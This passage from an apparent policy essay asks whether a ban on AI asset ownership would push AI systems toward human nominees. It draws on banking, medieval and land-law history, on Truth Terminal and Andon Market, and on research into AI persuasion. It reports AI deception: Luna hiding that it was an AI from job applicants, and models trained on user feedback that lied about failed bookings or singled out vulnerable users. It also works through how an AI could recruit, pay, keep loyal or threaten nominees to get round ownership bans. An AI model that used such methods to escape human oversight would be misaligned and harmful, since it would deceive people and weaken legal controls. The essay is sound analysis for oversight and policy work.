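The caps therefore probably sped up a change that had other causes. An asset ban could likewise speed up a shift towards AI that works through people, which customers may already be encouraging by rewarding systems that please them. If such systems spread after a ban, it will be hard to tell how much the ban contributed, and repealing it might not reverse the trend.

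The displacement had mixed effects. Savers with enough money to join a fund earned market rates at little risk, while those with too little were stuck with the capped rate. The smaller banks and savings institutions that the caps were supposed to protect lost out, because the funds invested mostly with large banks and corporations.

### Capital rules and the move to nonbank lenders

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Regulators require more capital against riskier loans. A bank that runs short of capital can raise more or sell loans to nonbanks, which are lenders that do not take insured deposits and face lighter rules.

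*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) measured these sales using a confidential federal register of large US corporate loans from 1993 to 2014. Several lenders share each loan, so the researchers could compare banks that held pieces of the same loan in the same year. This rules out that weaker banks sold more only because their loans were worse. Banks with less capital sold more, and nonbanks bought much of what they sold. The nonbank share of a loan averaged about 23 per cent, and it was 3.25 percentage points higher when the capital of the loan's banks was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) lower.

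Another test used Basel III, the international agreement that tightened capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis. Quirks in the US version left some banks unexpectedly short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending. These banks also sold loans, and nonbanks again bought them. The shift was larger in mortgages. Irani and colleagues cite work by Buchak and others, who found that nonbanks doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015. Buchak and others attributed most of the increase to constraints on banks.

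In the 2008 crisis, borrowers had more trouble renewing loans that nonbanks had funded, and the prices of those loans fell further. The damage was concentrated in loans funded by lenders such as hedge funds and broker-dealers, whose own investors or creditors could withdraw their money quickly. Nonbanks with stable funding bought loans during the crisis, as did well-capitalised banks. Irani and colleagues do not conclude that the shift to nonbanks was bad overall, because it may have brought benefits that the study did not measure.

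Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, may not be a similar case. It reached $1.7 trillion in 2023, and a common explanation is that capital rules drove banks out of this lending. Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein (2024) dispute this in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit*. They studied business development companies, funds that lend mostly to mid-sized firms and publish detailed accounts. If these funds existed to escape capital requirements, they should hold less capital than banks, but they held more. The median fund's capital was 36 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk as a bank's would be. In a simulated severe recession, the average fund's ratio was still 30.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for the average bank in the Federal Reserve's 2024 tests.

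Capital rules still seem to have affected the form of the lending, because banks now lend to the funds. In calculating its required capital, a bank counts a direct loan to a mid-sized firm at full value but a well-secured loan to a fund at only 20 per cent. If the capital requirement is 10 per cent, lending $100 to a firm requires $10 of capital and earns about $6.50 a year above the benchmark interest rate, while lending $100 to a fund requires $2 and earns about $2.65. Before losses and running costs, the bank earns 65 cents per dollar of capital from the firm and about $1.33 from the fund.

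Chernenko and colleagues add that banks can also avoid the cost of close supervision by lending through funds they manage themselves. The banks' money still reaches the same kind of borrower, but through an intermediary. An asset ban could similarly add a person between the AI system and the assets while changing little about how the assets are used.

### Counts of displacement in crime prevention

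Studies of financial avoidance tend to start from markets that have already moved, which makes displacement look more common than it is. Criminologists have measured displacement more systematically. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder to commit in particular settings, for example with better locks or lighting. In 26 per cent of the 574 observations of possible side effects, crime moved to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. In 27 per cent, crime also fell somewhere the project had not covered, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

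Thirteen of the studies made it possible to compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime the project prevented. Where crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the projects were still worthwhile. Braga and colleagues (2019), in *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction*, later reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in small high-crime areas and found that the benefits were more likely than the crime to spread to surrounding streets.

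These counts probably miss some displacement, because evaluators mostly look close to the project. They would not include a burglar who switches to online fraud, for example. Still, they are good evidence that a blocked activity does not always reappear in full. An asset ban might also have a diffusion of benefits. If a bank starts checking who really controls its accounts, to find those run for an AI system, it could also uncover nominees who act for criminals.

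### What decides whether a restriction backfires

Suppose a fraction d of a restricted activity reappears elsewhere, and each unit that reappears does h times as much harm as before. Ignoring enforcement costs, the restriction increases total harm only if d × h is greater than 1. In the two-channel example, d was about 0.29, so h would have to exceed about 3.4.

The fraction that reappears depends first on how good the substitutes are. A money market fund did most of what a savings account did and paid more. For an AI system, money in a nominee's account is almost as good as its own as long as the nominee follows its instructions, because a cloud provider charges the same price either way. But a nominee can refuse, die or keep the money. Influence over an operator is an even weaker substitute, because operators have their own plans for their profits.

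Barriers to switching can slow displacement and then make it permanent. Savers had to learn what a fund was, give up deposit insurance and find at least $500, and most of the money arrived only after the gap in rates had grown large. Once savers had moved, they tended to stay. According to Cook and Duffield's figures, the funds' assets barely fell in 1976 and early 1977, even though the funds paid less than a savings account could. Recruiting a nominee may likewise take much more effort than keeping the arrangement going.

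Rule-makers have the most freedom to limit an activity displaced by an earlier restriction while it is still small. In 1976, a limit on money market funds would have upset the customers of about 35 funds. By November 1982, the funds had almost 13 million accounts, and any limit would have angered millions of savers. A legislature that wanted to stop nominees from holding assets for AI systems would likewise find it easier before many people relied on the income.

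The relative harm, h, can be above or below 1. It was above 1 for a drinker who switched from prescribed whiskey to bad bootleg liquor, and probably for corporate loans that ended up with hedge funds before 2008. It may be below 1 for private credit, where the new lenders have much larger buffers against losses. Visibility also matters. Regulators could read a money market fund's accounts, but bootleggers hid their operations. Nominee ownership falls in between, because outsiders can see who holds title more easily than who has control.

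### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Kane's cycle starts with people who lose money because of a rule and can act to avoid the loss. Under Regulation Q, both savers and banks had reason to look for ways round the caps. Under an asset ban like Ohio's, the people who run AI systems lose no money in this way, because they keep the earnings. They have little reason to help an agent own assets, so deliberate avoidance by firms could be much weaker than it was in banking.

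A bank that wanted to escape the caps had to pay lawyers to design something new, but selection can produce avoidance without a plan. Such avoidance is harder to police, because there may be no scheme to uncover and nobody who intended to break the rule. It is also more limited, because unplanned selection can only spread existing variants and add small changes to them, whereas a lawyer can invent an arrangement that no one has tried. An AI agent that could read the law and plan around it would combine planning with selection, and would be more like the banks Kane described.

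AI systems may also adapt faster than banks did. Market rates had risen well above the old caps by 1966, but the first money market fund opened six years later. Banks then waited ten years for permission to offer a matching account. Operators can revise an agent's prompt every day, while Ohio's legislature works in two-year sessions. According to Kane's 1981 account, rapid change should widen the gap between firms and regulators. Regulators and banks might also respond faster by using AI, but a legislature would still have to hold hearings and vote.

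The need to recruit people can also limit how quickly AI systems get around a ban on owning assets. A money market fund could attract thousands of savers with one advertisement because it offered them a better return on their own money. An AI system that needs a nominee has to find someone willing to hold assets for it and keep that person's cooperation. In this respect, rules that barred certain people from owning property are a closer parallel than caps on interest.

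## How human nominees hold assets for an owner who is barred

Someone barred by law from owning property can have a friend, relative or hired stranger hold it as a nominee. The barred owner keeps control and usually takes the benefit, such as the rent. Financial regulators already look for this split in companies. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network explains that a registry may list one owner while another person, the beneficial owner, controls and profits from the company. Regulators looking for a beneficial owner assume that there is a human at the end of the chain of ownership. Knobel suggests that an AI agent could hire a nominee remotely to set up a company, and then the nominee might be the only human to find.

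Most nominees are lawful and unremarkable. Stockbrokers, for example, often hold clients' shares in the broker's name, and a court would order a broker who refused to hand them over to do so. A barred owner can't get such an order and so depends on the nominee's goodwill.

### The price of loyalty

An AI system cannot sue a nominee, because only a legal person can bring a case. If a nominee sells the assets and keeps the money, in law he has only sold his own property. Unless the system can sue through a company, it has to keep the nominee loyal by payment, reciprocity, affection, belief or threat.

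Payment alone is expensive. Suppose a nominee holds an asset worth V and receives a fee of f a year, and that he discounts future income at a rate r, so that the fees are worth f/r to him today. Let L be the money value he puts on everything else he would lose by betrayal, such as a friendship, a cause or his safety. If he has no fear of the law and thinks only of his own interest, he stays loyal when

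f/r + L ≥ V

In an invented example, a nominee holds an asset worth $1 million, the discount rate is 10 per cent, and L is the value of what the nominee would lose, besides the fee, by taking the asset. If L is zero, the fee must be at least $100,000 a year, which is the whole return on an asset that earns 10 per cent. If L is $600,000, a fee of $40,000 a year is enough. Many people would keep a promise even at a loss. But a system that people are fond of, believe in or fear can pay its nominees far less than one that can offer only money, so an asset ban could reward skill with people.

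The nominee's fee can be a service instead of cash. An agent that invests the assets well or runs the nominee's business gives him a reason to continue the arrangement. But this incentive is weaker when the agent is an AI system than when it is a human partner, because the nominee could take the assets and then pay for another copy of the same model.

Under Ohio's House Bill 469, the system's operator could also claim the assets, using the bill's attribution clause to try to recover them from an outside nominee. The operator's own position would be much safer. If she did whatever the system recommended, she would be a nominee in practice without having agreed to anything unusual.

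### Uses and mortmain in medieval England

The Franciscan friars who reached England in 1224 followed a rule that forbade them to own anything, individually or as an order. They still needed somewhere to live, so donors gave land to townspeople to hold for the friars' use. From 1245 the papacy also acted as a nominee, claiming title to goods that the order used. These arrangements depended on religious belief, since a townsman who admired the friars would probably fear God's judgement if he cheated them. But belief did not bind the nominee permanently. In 1322 Pope John XXII, who was quarrelling with the order about poverty, gave up the papacy's title to most of its goods.

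The friars had barred themselves from owning property, but the state barred monasteries from acquiring land. Lords lost revenue when land passed to a monastery, because they collected payments when a tenant died or left a child as heir, and a monastery did neither. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279, named after the "dead hand" that kept land permanently, therefore prohibited transfers to religious bodies. Friends could instead hold land for a monastery's benefit, until Parliament extended the ban to such land in 1391. Monasteries could also buy a licence from the Crown to acquire land lawfully.

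Most medieval landowners who set up uses were not barred from owning land. They generally could not leave it by will, however, and their heirs owed dues to the lord. A knight could avoid both problems by transferring his land to several friends, who promised to let him live on it and to pass it on as he directed. The common-law courts treated the friends as the owners and did not enforce the promise. Some friends kept the land, and the people who lost out petitioned the chancellor, one of the king's chief ministers. By the early fifteenth century he was regularly ordering nominees to do what they had promised. By 1500 a large part of English land was held in this way.

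The chancellor's orders made a nominee's character much less important. The nominee no longer had to love or fear the landowner, as long as a court could find him and enforce the arrangement. An AI system barred from legal personhood must still depend on its nominee's character, as landowners did before those orders, for as long as courts refuse to recognise it as a party.

Henry VIII was losing dues to the arrangement, and in 1536 he attacked it with the Statute of Uses. The statute moved title to whoever had the benefit of the land, which made that person liable for the dues. Lawyers found gaps in it, and within about a century the chancellor's court was enforcing a new version of the use, the ancestor of the modern trust. The statute's remedy would not work on an AI system that is barred from holding title, because the law could not move title to it.

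### California's alien land laws

Records from California's bans on landowning by Asian immigrants show more clearly which nominee arrangements survived. In the early twentieth century, federal law let only white people and people of African descent naturalise. California's Alien Land Law of 1913, aimed mainly at Japanese farmers, barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from buying farmland and limited their leases to three years.

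Children born in the United States were citizens and could own land, so many families put farms in a child's name, with a parent as guardian. Others bought through a citizen friend or a company in which citizens held most of the shares. In 1920 the state's voters approved a stricter law that ended the leases and stopped ineligible immigrants from buying shares in companies that owned farmland. It also presumed evasion when an ineligible immigrant paid for land and a citizen took title, and barred ineligible parents from acting as guardians of their children's farms. The California Supreme Court struck down the guardianship rule in 1922.

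The law of 1913 did little to stop Japanese immigrants from acquiring land. Their holdings grew from about 27,000 acres in 1913 to about 75,000 in 1920, according to figures historians often cite. Holdings fell sharply after the stricter law.

| Farmland held by Japanese immigrants | 1920 (acres) | 1925 (acres) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 74,769 | 41,898 | 56% |
| Leased | 192,150 | 76,397 | 40% |
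| Total | 266,919 | 118,295 | 44% |

The ban therefore had a large effect, even though nominees were available. The collapse in crop prices after 1920 also contributed, and many American farmers gave up land too. Some of the remaining farms did not depend on nominees, because families had bought them lawfully before 1913. However, the figures probably miss some informal arrangements, such as a farmer who ran a farm while appearing on paper as its hired foreman.

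Much of the land that families kept in this way depended on relationships that predated the law. In 1934 Kajiro Oyama paid for six acres and put them in the name of his six-year-old son, Fred. Fred was unlikely to sell the land, and his father was his guardian. The law therefore favoured immigrants who had American-born children or a citizen they trusted. An AI system has no relatives and would have to build such loyalty without an existing relationship.

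The main threat to the Oyamas came from the state of California, which went to court to take the land in 1944, while the federal government was excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The US Supreme Court ruled in the son's favour in 1948, and California's own supreme court struck down the alien land law in 1952.

Some later laws cover more than title. Nine states have at some point restricted corporate farming, according to Knorr's law review note *Saving the American Dream*. South Dakota's law covers any interest in farmland, whether "legal, beneficial or otherwise". Oklahoma first banned corporations from owning farmland and later banned them from running farms. A corporation that did not hold title but kept the benefit or the management would therefore still break the law in those states, unless it qualified for an exemption.

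### Truth Terminal's wallet

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI system with a fortune, has always depended on a human to hold it. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in Wellington, New Zealand, created the chatbot in 2024 and put it on social media, where it posted jokes and manifestos. Admirers sent it meme tokens, which are cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on attention. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, reported that it had more than 500 tokens worth $43 million. Much of that value was only on paper, because selling the tokens quickly would have sharply lowered their prices.

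CryptoRank called Truth Terminal the owner of this portfolio, but also noted that humans control AI agents' wallets. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the bot could only produce text and memes, not trade. Ayrey announced that he managed the wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar body, and would leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way of governing them. He later sold the bot's holdings of one token, Fartcoin, privately. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reported that Ayrey made the sale conditional on the tokens being "held responsibly".

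Ayrey therefore had an owner's practical powers and the final say. The bot had influence because he chose to give it some. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), a feature about the pair, describes him asking the bot about its desires and working to carry them out. He seems to have been loyal out of belief, though the feature also reports that the bot made him and others a lot of money. If he had stopped listening, the bot could have complained to its followers, but it could not have taken him to court.

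By October 2025 Ayrey was building a non-profit foundation to protect Truth Terminal's autonomy until governments give AI systems legal rights. A foundation could solve part of the loyalty problem, because courts can hold its officers to its stated purposes, much as the chancellor held nominees to their promises. But the officers would still decide what those purposes required, and the bot would have no legal standing to object.

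Truth Terminal became rich by amusing people, though it had no right to own property. This fits the prediction that skill with people can bring in resources when ownership is impossible. But it is a single case, famous because it was so unusual, and Ayrey's willingness to take a chatbot's wishes seriously is probably rare.

### Who runs Andon Market

An AI agent has much more control at Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, took a three-year lease, gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff.

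Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and presents Luna as "Owner". In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna first said that it owned and operated the shop, but later explained, correctly, that Andon Labs Inc. fully owns it. The founders had to sign the lease themselves, one of them told USA Today, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs also employs the workers, so Luna owns nothing and is not their legal employer.

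It is harder to establish who controls the assets. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, lists access to the bank account among the agent's powers and mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved first. But Luna told Sherwood News that it asks a board at Andon Labs to approve policy changes and big expenses, and Moneywise reports that the company's staff approve significant purchases.

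The shop first dismissed a worker in August 2026, after the worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna decides most of what happens in the shop from day to day, but Andon Labs can overrule any decision and has prompted at least one important one.

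Andon Labs isn't a nominee in the usual sense, because it follows its own plans and uses the shop as an experiment. Luna also has little personal influence over the staff. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), one employee called his boss "a damn near non-entity" and said the job was his easiest ever. If Andon Labs shut the shop, nothing suggests that the workers would try to keep Luna running.

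Luna's hiring is less reassuring. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and explained that mentioning this in a job advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". Needing to fill the jobs was enough to cause this, without any specific training to hide what it was. An agent looking for nominees would have the same reason to be vague about being an AI, and a stronger one if holding assets for an AI were illegal.

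Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. A later agent in Luna's job might remember its own policies and have more influence over its staff.

### Services through which agents hire people

AI agents can now hire strangers through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets them advertise tasks, choose workers and pay them. Within months, the site reported more than 776,000 registered workers, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up.

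Registered workers greatly outnumber the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. These listings offered 12,049 places for workers, of which 0.8 per cent were filled, according to the paper. The median pay was $25. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and emailed him, which he found off-putting.

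It is unclear how many of the employers are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the listings, or 32.7 per cent, came through channels meant for software. The figure is only a rough guide, because people can use those channels too and agents can post through the ordinary website. By 31 May the apparent share of agents was lower. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman, as rival services had almost none. The platforms labelled the requester as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72. Those 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare warns that the labels do not show who designed or controlled a task.

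The labels also did little to help workers tell whether a person, an agent or an automated script was hiring. In February the site's data described the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that had arrived through a software channel.

When an AI agent hires workers through the site, the money belongs to the person or company that sets the agent's goal and funds the account. JURIST explains that the agent usually works for the company or developer who connected it, and that payments are made by ordinary card or bank transfer, which require an account holder. The agent has no legal identity, so someone else must be the party to any contract with a worker, possibly the developer, the account holder or the platform. The owner of the money can stop the agent, but the agent may decide which tasks to advertise and which workers to choose.

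These workers photograph buildings, deliver parcels or write text for a fee, and nobody asks most of them to hold anything valuable, so they are not nominees. An errand requires trust for only an hour, and the site can hold the payment until the work is done, whereas a nominee must be trusted for years with an asset he could sell at any time. The services make it easier to find people but do not ensure their loyalty, and an agent needs someone else's money to use them. Recruiting on these sites is therefore closer to the case in which an asset ban reduces recruitment as well as ownership.

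### Nominees as a safeguard

Nominees are hard to keep loyal, which may be a good reason to make AI systems depend on them. A nominee can refuse an instruction, report the arrangement or steal the money, whereas a system that owned its assets outright could spend them without anyone's agreement. The police can also arrest a nominee. Knobel argues that no punishment can deter an AI agent, since "there is no 'jail' for AI", and therefore wants every company to have at least one human who is liable for it.

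This safeguard gets stronger as the assets grow. In the earlier example, a nominee who would lose something he valued at $600,000 if he betrayed the owner needed a fee of 4 per cent a year to hold $1 million. To hold $2 million, he would need 7 per cent, or $140,000 a year. Spreading the assets among more people reduces the temptation for each but increases the number who might talk. If each of twenty nominees had an independent 5 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one would defect would be about 64 per cent.

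The argument is convincing for nominees the system has simply hired, but weaker for the nominees of a system that has survived for a long time. Systems whose nominees steal from them or report them lose their assets and drop out, so those that remain will tend to have the most devoted or frightened nominees. People looking at a successful system would find humans in all the required positions, few of whom would ever refuse its instructions.

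A nominee who doesn't know that he is working for an AI system, or who sees only a small part of a larger plan, has little reason to refuse. Legal liability can also discourage a nominee from reporting the system, because if he broke the law by holding its assets, he would have to confess in order to expose it. The system could use his liability to threaten him.

Andon Labs is a much better safeguard than a lone nominee would be, because it watches Luna closely, expects it to fail and loses little by overruling it. Ayrey was also free to refuse Truth Terminal's wishes, but he was less willing to because he had set out to fulfil them. Whether nominees would restrain AI systems in general depends largely on how far those systems can change what people want.

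## Evidence that AI can persuade, recruit and keep people

AI systems can change people's political opinions in conversations of about ten minutes, and they can get some people to sign a petition or give away a pound. None of the large experiments tested whether people would hold money for an AI system or break the law for one. Other experiments have found that selection on human response, in which people reward or copy the systems they respond to best, often makes AI more persuasive and tends to make it less honest.

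### How far AI can change opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points relative to a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

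Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to supply facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told to tell stories or appeal to the person's values, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because one model that was told to make things up made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

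AI models also outperform people who persuade for a living, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for research and received bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

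The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

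Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a system that works with someone every day can repeat its arguments. If, for illustration, each monthly conversation added 12 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survived until the next, the effect just after each conversation would level off at 12 / (1 − 0.4), or 20 points. In practice, people may tire of the arguments, so later conversations could add less.

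### Persuasion in everyday use

In these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid participants to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

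The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, which amounted to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points on the same question.

The hidden campaign was weak largely because the chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but by the end 40 per cent of those people had still never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

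A general-purpose chatbot that tried to make its users favour AI ownership would face the same problem, because few people ever raise the subject. An agent that manages its operator's money has many chances to influence how the money is used, because the operator asks it about the money all the time. An earlier stage of the same experiment suggests that such chances matter. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot told to present it favourably, participants' views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

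### From opinions to money and legal risk

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, not just change their minds. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 UK adults, AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave about eight pence more of a small bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

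In the last of the four experiments that compared AI with human experts, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people who had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new donation decision four and a half months later.

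In the petition experiments, the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a modest link between the two. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. If nominees are like the signers, an AI system would recruit them mainly from people who already sympathise with it. Andy Ayrey, who holds Truth Terminal's assets, fits that pattern.

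The experiments are good evidence that AI can get small favours from strangers, but weak evidence that it can find and keep nominees, because serving as a nominee is a much bigger commitment. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away a bonus they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the petition study's actions as relatively low-cost and leave open whether the effects extend to higher stakes.

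Average effects may also be the wrong measure, because a system needs only a few nominees. If one user in 10,000 would agree to hold assets for an AI system, asking a million users would yield 100 nominees. But if one user in 100 reported the request, it would also lead to 10,000 reports. A system that could predict who was likely to agree would avoid most of those reports, so picking out receptive people could matter more than general persuasiveness.

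### Training on users' approval

Training can produce that ability without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a booking tool failed but the user could not see the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

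The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in this model, because these tests mostly measure average behaviour.

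Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk customers out of booking at all.

One can conclude only so much from simulated users, since the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that their results still matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, which found that training models on human judges' approval led them to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

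In their 2025 study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 real conversations to train a program that predicted how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the program picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of open models from Meta's Llama family by 2.3 points and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points. One small model improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o from 2024. The method added only about 0.6 points to the leading companies' own models, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

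In the same study, the researchers tried another form of selection, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This, however, had no significant effect on persuasion and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the most direct test of competition for people's approval. Its title refers to competitive success that comes at the cost of safe and honest behaviour. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 people simulated by the language model GPT-4o mini chose between them.

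El and Zou used two training methods. One trained the model to imitate whichever version the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the reasons audience members gave. They compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55 per cent of the comparisons, where 50 per cent would be a tie. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content.

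Text feedback usually led to larger gains. The table gives its results, with harmful messages as a share of all messages.

| Task | Harmful content | Qwen: gain in win rate | Qwen: harmful share, before and after | Llama: gain in win rate | Llama: harmful share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.52 | 0.91% to 1.27% | 5.93 | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 3.04 | 5.70% to 7.23% | 4.87 | 5.08% to 6.41% |
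| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 3.04 | 26.69% to 29.87% | 4.87 | 23.02% to 24.97% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 7.51 | 1.66% to 4.79% | 2.43 | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.51 | 1.60% to 1.86% | 2.43 | 0.98% to 1.37% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention its material, while the trained model's pitch described soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

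The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures, but two of its three pairings combine results from different training methods or models. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure is a gain of 6.26 points in Llama's win rate under the imitation method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, while the 14.0 per cent rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism. The social media figures do belong together. Qwen gained 7.5 points while its disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, from a low base of 1.66 per cent of posts.

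Some of the changes involve very few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales, for example, rose from about nine to about thirteen pitches in 1,024. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by personal biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

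El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. The gain was close to that with the simulated audience.

Deception can explain very little of that success. After training, about one more pitch in 300 misrepresented its product. Even if each of those pitches had turned a loss into a win, they would have added about a third of a percentage point to the win rate, which rose by about six points. The extra misrepresentation was probably a side effect of learning to write more appealing pitches, much as selection for short answers made the agents in the arithmetic market less accurate. This makes the problem harder to spot, because a developer who checked only whether customers liked the pitches would see an improvement.

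### Personas that spread through their users

The experiments measured brief encounters, but some people have spent months working on behalf of a chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes Reddit users who came to believe that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being. Lopez calls the characters these chatbots took on "Spiral Personas" because they often talked about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Nearly all the cases date from after January 2025, and they became common that April. Most began with GPT-4o.

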